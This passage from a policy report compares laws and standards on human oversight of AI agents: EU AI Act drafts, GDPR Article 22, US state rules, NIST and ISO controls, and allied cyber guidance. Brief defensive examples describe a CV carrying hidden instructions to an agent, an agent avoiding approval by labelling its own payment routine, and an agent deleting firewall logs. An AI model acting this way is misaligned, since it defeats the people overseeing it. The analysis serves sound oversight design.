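All three categories remain available for the ranking. A review can come after the agent's output and still precede the harm, so a daily check is enough here, whereas a weekly one might come five days too late. The provider could reasonably choose the cheapest measure that leaves some time to spare before the harm.

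None of the three is fast enough for the medical certificate. Reviewing old emails may prevent the next mistake, but it cannot undo the disclosure of someone's diagnosis to a stranger. Two pre-execution checks would still work. An automatic limit could block any attachment that names a different applicant, and an approval gate could hold the email until a recruiter releases it. With the approval gate, the recruiter has time to check the email because the two seconds begin only when she approves it.

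Holding every email for 15 minutes would also help, because the ten-minute response to an alert would then be fast enough. What counts as "technically infeasible" therefore depends partly on how the provider designs the product. Some systems can't wait, such as one that has to react to a sudden fault in an electricity network, but most office agents can. An employer loses little if a rejection goes out 15 minutes later, so the provider of such an agent should have to consider a delay before it can rely on infeasibility.

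The calculation also shows why the draft needs its clause on overload. If the system produces 100 alerts an hour and each takes five minutes to decide, they create 500 minutes of work every hour, enough for more than eight people. With one recruiter on duty, the queue grows until the recruiter can no longer respond within ten minutes.

### What the logs have to prove: prEN 18229-1

The logging draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

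This test is useful but narrow. It would expose an agent that had drifted after an update or that someone was using for a different job. It doesn't directly cover whether a recruiter looked at a rejection or had enough information to overrule it. The definition also doesn't include the deployer or the applicant among the people who might need to verify something, although the draft does include logging that helps deployers monitor the system.

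The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. A missed daily review could therefore count as an event, and recording it would be valuable because an ordinary activity log has no entry for something that didn't happen. The draft's examples are mostly technical: sensor values, use of computing resources, accuracy, security status and data quality. None is a tool call or a human decision, but the list is open-ended, so a provider may log both. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to record.

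The amount of traceability depends on the risk. The provider first determines what level suits the system's purpose, then checks the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of additional requirements. Under the first entry in the table, if any of these situations could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed.

For the medical certificate, this could mean keeping logs well beyond the Act's normal minimum of six months. The applicant may learn of the disclosure only a year later, when an acquaintance mentions the illness, and a company that kept its logs for six months could no longer show which email carried the file. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the provider has to choose a retention period before it knows when anyone will discover the harm. It also depends on the provider having foreseen the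 hazard.

### Acceptable risk and hostile input

Providers base their calculations of both reaction time and traceability on their own risk assessments. The risk management draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. Two providers of similar recruitment agents could therefore follow the same procedure and disagree on whether one wrongly disclosed certificate in 10,000 emails is tolerable. An auditor could more easily check that each provider had set a criterion and kept to it than judge whether the criterion was a good one.

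CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the cybersecurity draft, is relevant to pre-execution control because an attacker may try to use the agent's permissions. It supports Article 15(5) and covers threats such as poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and theft of confidential information, mostly with separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving them. A CV with hidden instructions to the recruitment agent would seem to belong in the section on generative AI, which is about a page long. No heading mentions agents, tool calls or permissions, so the contents list gives no sign that the draft requires an enforcement point outside the model.

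### The two international standards

Logs that follow ISO/IEC 24970 may also record what people do. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the draft of the time, in which routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight (interventions by users or operators) each trigger logging. The entries can include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Such a log could show that a particular recruiter overrode a rejection at 14:02. It is less clear that it would show her approving a rejection unchanged, because approval isn't obviously an intervention.

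Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. This division follows a 1991 cooperation agreement between ISO, the international standards organisation, and CEN, which aims to avoid duplicate work. ISO/IEC 24970 is voluntary by itself, but prEN 18229-1 lists it among the documents whose content forms part of the European standard's requirements. If the Commission cites the European standard, a provider that wants the presumption of conformity will have to follow the relevant parts of the international one too. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international text had reached its final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a project to adopt the 2026 edition as a European standard.

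ISO/IEC 42105 has a weaker position because it offers guidance on human oversight, which a provider can depart from without breaching a requirement. DIN's *Information technology* lists a November 2025 draft and no European committee, which suggests that nobody is currently turning it into a European standard. Its influence will probably come through contracts and through auditors looking for good practice.

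### Several agents, several logs

Nannini and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 42105 assumes one bounded system with discrete outputs. The objection also applies to the European drafts, because their definitions refer to a single AI system and none of their published headings covers chains of agents.

Suppose the recruitment agent uses another company's agent to check references. A former employer doesn't answer, so the checking agent returns a score of zero. The recruitment agent treats the zero as a terrible reference and rejects the applicant. Each agent matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, so each could pass the traceability test separately, even though the mistake came from their different definitions of zero.

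The drafts offer some help. The logging draft recognises that events can form a causal chain. The risk management draft takes its definition of foreseeable misuse from the Act, and that definition includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would also treat components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. That should work reasonably well if one company assembles both agents and is responsible for the result.

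It works less well if the agents come from separate companies and interact only when one calls the other. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 did not require a fixed log format, and its information model was only an example. An investigator may then have two accurate logs with different identifiers and no reliable way to match the request in one with the answer in the other. Requiring both agents to record a shared reference number for each request would solve much of this problem with little extra work.

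## Automated decisions about people: when a human must decide

A job applicant rejected by an AI recruitment agent is likely to care more about whether a person made the decision than about a log showing that the software matched the version on the market. Whether a person decided largely determines her rights under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, but matters much less under a new Colorado law.

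These laws cover decisions with serious effects on an individual, such as refusing someone a job, a loan or a home.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An agent that rejects applicants on its own is therefore a clear case of a decision covered by Article 22.

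In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle. A company can breach the article even if nobody invokes it, although its wording, a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, suggests that the applicant has to object first.

An employer therefore needs an exception before it lets the agent reject anyone. There are three:

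- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Consent is doubtful in recruitment because an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses. An employer would probably have to argue that automation is necessary to deal with the number of applications. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as the health information in a medical certificate.

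Even when an exception applies, the employer must tell applicants that it uses automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If it relies on contract or consent, it must also let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Applicants get this intervention only after a rejection, and only if they ask for it. If a person takes part before the decision is made, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated, and Article 22 may not apply.

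Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains the word "solely" as the absence of meaningful and active human participation, so a decision is still "solely" automated if a person's only part in it is a token click.

The EU has not changed the article, and Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists it as still in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That proposal was separate from the regulation that delayed the AI Act's oversight duties.

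### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

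If that had settled the matter, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as the decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender draws strongly on the score, the agency that produces it is making an automated decision under Article 22. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the obligation to comply then falls on the credit agency, not just the lender.

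A loan officer at the bank may read every file carefully, but that doesn't change how SCHUFA produced the score. Her review matters only if it makes the score less decisive, and the Court set no threshold for that. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so a case with weaker evidence that lenders rely on the score could end differently.

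Suppose a software company scores job applicants for several employers, who almost never interview anyone scoring below 60. Under the Court's reasoning, the software company may be making the decisions even though a recruiter at each employer signs the rejections. But SCHUFA handled personal data on its own account, whereas many software companies act only on their customers' instructions. The Court's concern about circumvention also arose because three parties were involved, so an employer that runs its own agent has some basis for arguing that its case is different.

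### California: what the reviewer has to do

California considered a rule close to the SCHUFA approach and then dropped it. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covered technology that produces a score for a human reviewer to use as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement".

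Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test of human involvement, which has three parts. The reviewer must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output". A recruiter who sees a score of 62 has to know whether it predicts performance or merely measures similarity to past employees.
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information. For a job application, that surely includes the CV.
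- "have the authority to make or change the decision". A recruiter who can approve rejections but needs a manager's permission to reverse one probably fails this part.

The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus for now on the riskier use "without any human involvement", and that it may revisit the definition. Falling outside the definition is harder than that phrase suggests, because someone who clicks "approve" without reading anything is involved in the ordinary sense but does not meet the second part of the test.

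If the technology is covered, the business must give notice before using it, let people opt out, and explain on request how the technology reached the outcome. Exceptions to the opt-out include one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human and one for certain hiring decisions. The agency also removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, which still includes lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

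The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part, as the agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

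### The UK: a meaningful part in every decision

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and isn't retroactive. The new Articles 22A to 22D generally permit automated decisions with serious effects as long as the organisation provides safeguards, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data. The regulator describes the reform as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

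A British employer can therefore usually let an agent reject applicants without first looking for an exception. It must still check whether the safeguards apply, which they do if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* also requires the employer to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

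The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published the most detailed account of human involvement in any of these systems. Under its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. This review has to happen for each decision about a person, before the organisation applies it.

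Several forms of oversight described earlier fail this test:

- Reviewing a daily sample of rejections leaves the rest solely automated. The ICO expressly considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient.
- A rejection that goes out after ten minutes unless a recruiter objects has no human involvement if nobody looked at it.
- Building the system doesn't count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Limits on an agent's authority, of the kind that Baum and colleagues propose, would probably fail for the same reason, useful though they may be.
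- Review only after a complaint comes too late. In the ICO's example of a bank that sets credit limits by algorithm, no person looks at a case unless the customer challenges it, and the decision counts as automated.

An approval gate can meet the requirement for human involvement if the approver reviews the case and makes the decision. In the ICO's example, an attendance system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

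The draft also allows software to enforce limits that people set in advance. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts, software that rejects other cards is applying a human decision rather than making its own. By the same reasoning, an employer could probably have software reject nursing applicants who have no nursing licence. The employer couldn't defend an agent's judgment of an applicant's "motivation" this way, because the agent makes that judgment by evaluating the person.

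### Colorado: influence is enough

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as work, housing, credit, insurance and healthcare (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster (2026), technology meets the statutory definition of that phrase when its output is more than a trivial factor in making the decision or affecting its outcome, for instance because it ranks, scores or recommends.

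Having a human make the decision doesn't exempt the technology from this law. If the recruiter reads every CV but starts from the agent's ranking, the ranking may still influence whom she invites. The main way to avoid coverage is to use a tool that doesn't evaluate anyone. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists an exclusion for tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

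The employer must tell applicants that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the technology's role in plain language. The applicant can correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", although Lathrop GPM notes that the employer must provide this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addressed automation bias directly by requiring the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". Colorado provides this review as a remedy after the decision and does not require it before the employer decides.

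Colorado's duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same date as California's. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by x.AI might delay Colorado's. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date, and it described the two states' thresholds as "vastly different".

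The Colorado law's reach will depend partly on the attorney general's rules. An interim draft of 6 October presumed that a technology's output materially influences a decision. Under such a presumption, an employer would have to show that its recruiter was independent of the agent's score. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and asked the state to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard.

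### What an employer gains by adding a reviewer

These laws differ sharply in how much a human reviewer helps the employer. The table assumes that a recruitment agent scores applicants and drafts rejections, and that each law covers the employer.

| Rules | Recruiter approves rejections unread | Recruiter examines and decides each case first |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited without an exception | Outside Article 22, unless the score itself counts as the decision |
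| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Permitted with safeguards | Outside these articles |
| California | Notice, opt-out and access duties, with exceptions | Outside these duties |
| Colorado | Covered | Still covered if the output materially influences the decision |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Still high-risk |

The GDPR's ordinary data protection duties, such as accuracy and fairness, apply to both human and automated decisions. Under the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, having a human reviewer removes none of the employer's duties and adds a duty to equip the reviewer for that role.

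Lawyers advising businesses have noticed that human involvement can keep a technology outside California's definition. The National Law Review tells readers that sufficient involvement avoids "burdensome compliance activities" in this way. This isn't necessarily bad advice, because a rule that encourages employers to have somebody read applications properly does some good.

Examining an agent's proposed decisions takes much longer than simply approving them. Suppose the agent proposes 400 rejections for one vacancy. At five minutes each, a recruiter needs more than 33 hours to examine them. At five seconds each, she can approve them all in about 33 minutes. Both rates are assumptions, but any realistic ones would leave a large gap. The employer has to pay for most of a working week of review to fall outside the rules lawfully, while half an hour of clicking produces much the same approval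 records.

A recruiter's involvement can also leave the applicant worse off. In California, she may be entitled to notice and an explanation if the agent decides alone. If a recruiter meets the three-part test but nearly always defers to the agent, the applicant may get the same rejection without those rights. Colorado's approach avoids this because her rights depend on the agent's influence on the decision, which remains even when a recruiter signs off. However, that approach covers far more tools and leads to disputes over how small an influence must be to fall outside the law.

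### Nominal review, and how to prove it

Nominal review, in which a person formally approves a decision without really considering it, is common enough that regulators have found it in practice. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment and found that employers often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. In its draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) also noted evidence that practice on meaningful human involvement was inconsistent. These findings come from the regulator's engagement with employers and its policy work, and are not penalties.

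Courts have also examined what human reviewers actually did, not just the formal arrangement. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts through automated decisions under Article 22. Uber said its staff had been involved, but it had not shown that their role was more than symbolic. It was right to place the burden of proof on Uber, since the drivers could not see what happened inside the company.

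A regulator could begin with the times in the approval log. The recruiter made 400 approvals in 33 minutes, so she could not realistically have read 400 CVs. The log might also show whether she opened any CVs or saw only a score and a button. Her job description and training records would help show whether she understood the score and could overrule it.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the system is more ambiguous. In the SCHUFA case, refusal "in almost all cases" gave the CJEU evidence that the score was decisive. But a high agreement rate doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless, because a careful one will also agree with an accurate system most of the time. Whether the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes is more revealing. If the agent misread the dates on 20 CVs and the recruiter approved all 20 rejections, she probably didn't compare the CVs with the output.

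An employer that wants to rely on human involvement should therefore create the evidence as it makes each decision. The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how the human took part in the decision. A useful entry would include what the recruiter saw, when she opened it, what she decided and, at least in borderline cases, why. This would go beyond the AI Act's logging rules. Colorado requires employers to keep records demonstrating compliance for at least three years.

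Enforcement varies as much as the tests do. A breach of Article 22 can bring a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and according to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give an employer 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. An employer whose recruiter had been approving rejections without reading them could use that time to start a proper review, but most of the jobs would already have been filled.

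## NIST and ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary controls and how they treat agents

An organisation outside the scope of these laws can still follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) or seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Under either text, it decides and documents how people will oversee its AI systems. Neither specifies a check on an agent's payment before it goes through. SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security controls that long predates today's AI agents, does include such checks, including approval by two people.

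### The AI RMF: outcomes without mechanisms

The core of the framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which break down into short statements of a desired outcome. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains several on oversight:

- Govern 2.1: the organisation documents who is responsible for managing AI risks, and its staff are clear about it.
- Govern 3.2: its policies define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them.
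- Map 3.5: it defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
- Manage 2.4: it has mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use.
- Manage 4.1: its monitoring plans after deployment include ways to appeal against and override the system.

Suppose two companies use the same invoice agent. At the first, the agent cannot make a payment above €10,000 until the head of accounts approves it. At the second, the head of accounts reads the payment log every Friday. Both companies can define, assess and document their oversight process, so both can claim to have achieved Map 3.5, but only the first could have stopped a mistaken payment of €18,000. The assessment should expose this weakness in the Friday review, but it may not, because each company assesses its process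 against its own risk tolerance, which the framework also leaves it to set.

Manage 2.4 comes closest to a stop button. The company could meet it by revoking the agent's bank credentials or by shutting down the program around the model. It sets no time limit, although Measure 2.6 includes response times to failures among the safety metrics. Manage 2.4 also applies to systems that are going wrong, so it doesn't help much with one bad payment by an agent that otherwise works as intended.

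The wording is loose because the framework has to suit a spam filter as well as a trading system, and requiring someone to approve each output would make no sense for a spam filter. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and lets organisations choose among the categories. The companion Playbook, also voluntary, adds suggested actions and questions for organisations to document. A customer who hears that a supplier "follows the AI RMF" therefore learns little about whether anything checks the agent's tool calls. The customer would learn more by asking for the process that the supplier documented under Map 3.5.

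Version 1.0, from 2023, is still the published text. NIST is preparing a revision.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

To get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, an organisation must set an AI policy and assess the risks of its systems and their impact on people. It also compares its own measures with the 38 controls in Annex A and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

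Three parts of Annex A matter most for agents:

- Operation (A.6.2.6): the organisation documents what the system needs to keep running, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- Event logs (A.6.2.8): it decides at which stages of the system's life to keep logs, which must include the period when the system is in use.
- Responsible use (A.9.2 to A.9.4): it documents its processes and objectives for responsible use, and makes sure that people use the system as intended.

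The ISO/IEC 42001 control on event logs does not specify what an entry must contain, so an ordinary activity log could satisfy it. The standard's guidance on responsible use mentions human reviewers with authority to override the system, but organizations are not required to follow that guidance.

A NIST crosswalk matches the AI RMF's outcomes to clauses in a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs Govern 1.5, on monitoring and reviewing risk management, with clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A company can therefore reuse much of its work on one text for the other. But the crosswalk only pairs processes, so following both texts still doesn't produce an approval gate.

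To issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time. It attests that the management system for a stated range of activities conformed to the standard at the time of the audit, not that an agent is safe or that human approvers read what they approve.

A certificate's stated scope is easy to overlook. A software company may have a certificate for developing the invoice agent, while the customer who connects the agent to a bank account has none. A buyer who cares about checks before payment should read the scope and the statement of applicability, then ask to see the enforcement point's records for a few actual payments.

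### SP 800-53: access, privilege and two-person approval

SP 800-53 dates from 2005 and covers information systems of every kind. Several of its controls apply to an agent almost as they stand.

| Control | What it requires | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system enforces the permissions that the organisation has approved | The payment tool refuses a call outside the agent's permissions |
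| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people approve chosen commands or other actions | Two employees approve any payment above €10,000 |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | The agent can pay existing suppliers but can't change their bank details |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Records show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved | The entry identifies the agent, the payee and the result |
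| AU-9, protection of audit information | The system protects its records from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | The agent can't edit the log of its own payments |

An AI agent is a process acting for a user, so least privilege covers it without any change to the wording.

AC-3(2) leaves a blank for the organisation to fill in with the actions that need two approvals. If the company chooses payments above €10,000, the check on an €18,000 tool call could work like this:

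1. The enforcement point identifies the agent and confirms that it may pay this supplier.
2. It holds the call and shows the exact payee, account number and amount to two authorised employees.
3. Each employee approves or refuses separately. The payment stays blocked unless both approve.
4. If the agent changes the account number in the meantime, the enforcement point discards any approval and starts again.
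5. The enforcement point releases the call and records both names, what each person saw and the bank's answer.

The control requires only the two approvals, but the other steps are a sensible way to make those approvals meaningful. NIST's explanation of the control refers to two authorised individuals, so one clerk approving an agent's proposal does not meet the requirement, even if another AI model also approves it.

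Two-person approval mainly protects against a dishonest insider, who would need an accomplice. It is probably less effective against an agent's mistakes. If the agent misreads an invoice and both approvers see only its summary, they may well approve the same wrong figure. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk that two-person approval causes delay where safety depends on an immediate response.

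NIST publishes starting sets of controls, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. None of them includes AC-3(2), the control for dual authorization. A federal agency can therefore adopt the entire high baseline and still let an AI agent make large payments without requiring two people, or even one, to approve them.

### NIST's work on agents so far

NIST has several projects that could adapt these controls to agents. Some have new names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

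#### Control overlays

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could therefore fill in the open value in AC-3(2) by listing the tool calls that need two approvals.

NIST has not yet published a control overlay for AI agents. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and proposed five use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The annotated outline that followed, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as software that reviews CVs or assesses credit applications. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had no draft for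 agents. The finished overlays will be optional for most users, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

#### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The launch included requests for comment and plans for listening sessions, but no rules on approval, privilege or logs. On the initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform the industry's standards.

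#### Agent identity and authorisation

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which is part of NIST, is working on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. Its concept paper, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks questions on all three subjects but sets no controls:

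- On approval, how can an organisation tie an agent's identity to that of the person who authorises its action?
- On privilege, how can it give an agent the least access necessary when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- On logs, how can it make the record of an agent's actions and intent tamper-proof and verifiable?

The question on privilege shows a weakness in applying AC-6, the least-privilege control, to agents. A company can list the permissions a payroll program needs because the program does the same thing every month. An agent that has to "resolve this supplier's complaint" might need the contract, the payment history or the warehouse records. Granting access to everything in advance largely defeats least privilege, but if the company grants almost nothing, the agent will keep asking an employee for more access.

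*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, provides a summary of the responses and still invites comments. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with example implementations.

Fisher and Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, take clearer positions in a later NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. They warn that relying heavily on human approval creates "consent fatigue", in which people who are asked too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. They compare this to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. One remedy they mention is an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions. This could reduce the number of prompts, but its value depends on how well the enforcement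 point blocks departures from the plan.

They also object to people sharing their passwords with agents. This matters a great deal for two-person approval because if the invoice agent runs under a clerk's account, the log records the payment as the clerk's, and the agent may be able to supply the clerk's approval too. Unless the agent has its own identity, no one can say that a human approved what it did.

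### The allied cyber agencies' guidance

The most specific government advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It covers approval, privilege and logs. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency and one of the six, announced it on 1 May.

Agents should get human approval before they carry out high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval. They must not delegate that decision to the agent, because an agent that classifies its own actions could avoid the approval step by labelling a payment as routine.

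The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access each task needs, issuing credentials only when a high-impact action requires them, and authorizing every request afresh, which is known as complete mediation. In one scenario in the guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

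The agencies therefore want logs that the agent can't write to, and monitoring that compares its reports with independent system records. Requests to delete logs should wait for human approval. Another scenario shows why. An employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to.

There is no penalty for ignoring this advice, and companies that already use agents for important work may find it hard to accept the agencies' recommendation to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the recommendation rules out the €18,000 payment, and it seems odd alongside so much advice on high-impact actions. Part of the explanation is that an agent doing low-risk work can stray into something riskier, which the approval gate is meant to catch.

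The agencies' advice on moderate-stakes actions is less convincing. They suggest having several agents approve these actions, and add a human only when the stakes are high. Several agents that read the same forged invoice may all accept it, particularly if they run on the same model. The agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

### Where voluntary text becomes binding

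SP 800-53 is effectively mandatory for US federal agencies. Federal information security law and a mandatory standard, FIPS 200, require them to choose controls from the catalogue, starting from the baseline for each system's impact level. An agency that runs an AI agent on a moderate-impact system therefore has to limit the agent's privileges and keep audit records, even without a rule that mentions AI. A private company has no such duty unless it accepts one, usually in a contract.

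Governments can also build the AI RMF into their own policies. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's AI use policy, cites Govern 2.1, a general outcome about clear roles, for its rules on human review. Before releasing AI-assisted work, an employee must review it and should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". For repetitive work, such as reading text from scanned pages, checking a sample may be enough.

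#### High-impact AI in federal agencies

The White House budget office's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, sets binding rules on AI for federal agencies and was still the governing policy in August 2026. It requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, broadly AI that could affect people's rights or safety. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe. An agency that can't follow them must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. A companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, extends these practices to contracts with suppliers.

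The memo doesn't require an approval gate for every high-impact action. Certain uses, including federal employment decisions, are presumed high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the agency's action, but the agency can still conclude that a particular use is not.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged agencies to reach that conclusion more often. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM therefore concludes that most uses of AI to evaluate applicants are not high-impact.

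OPM's test requires more than a signature. An official who reads only the AI's summary of an application has not independently reviewed the supporting data. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome even if it doesn't make the decision. The objection is serious because the exemption means an agency that relies on independent review no longer has to test the tool or monitor its effects under the memo, so it may not notice that its officials accept nearly every recommendation. Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, human sign-off would not change the tool's category.

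#### People and records

Some agencies may lack the staff for this kind of review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. Rojas wants agents to work with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring and report back afterwards. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

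Rojas's approach has support in SP 800-53, which includes least privilege in its moderate and high baselines and two-person approval in none. But it can't entirely replace human judgment. If an agent handled farm loan applications, tight permissions could stop it from opening tax files it didn't need, but they wouldn't show whether it had refused a loan for a bad reason.

An agency would need good records to find that out later, and security logs may not be enough. In August 2026, the National Archives issued guidance on when agencies must preserve AI material as federal records. Using AI does not by itself create such a record, and no single approach fits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency that wants to explain a refused loan years later should therefore decide which prompts, outputs and approvals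 to keep before it switches the agent on.

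## Singapore's framework for AI agents, with China and South Korea compared

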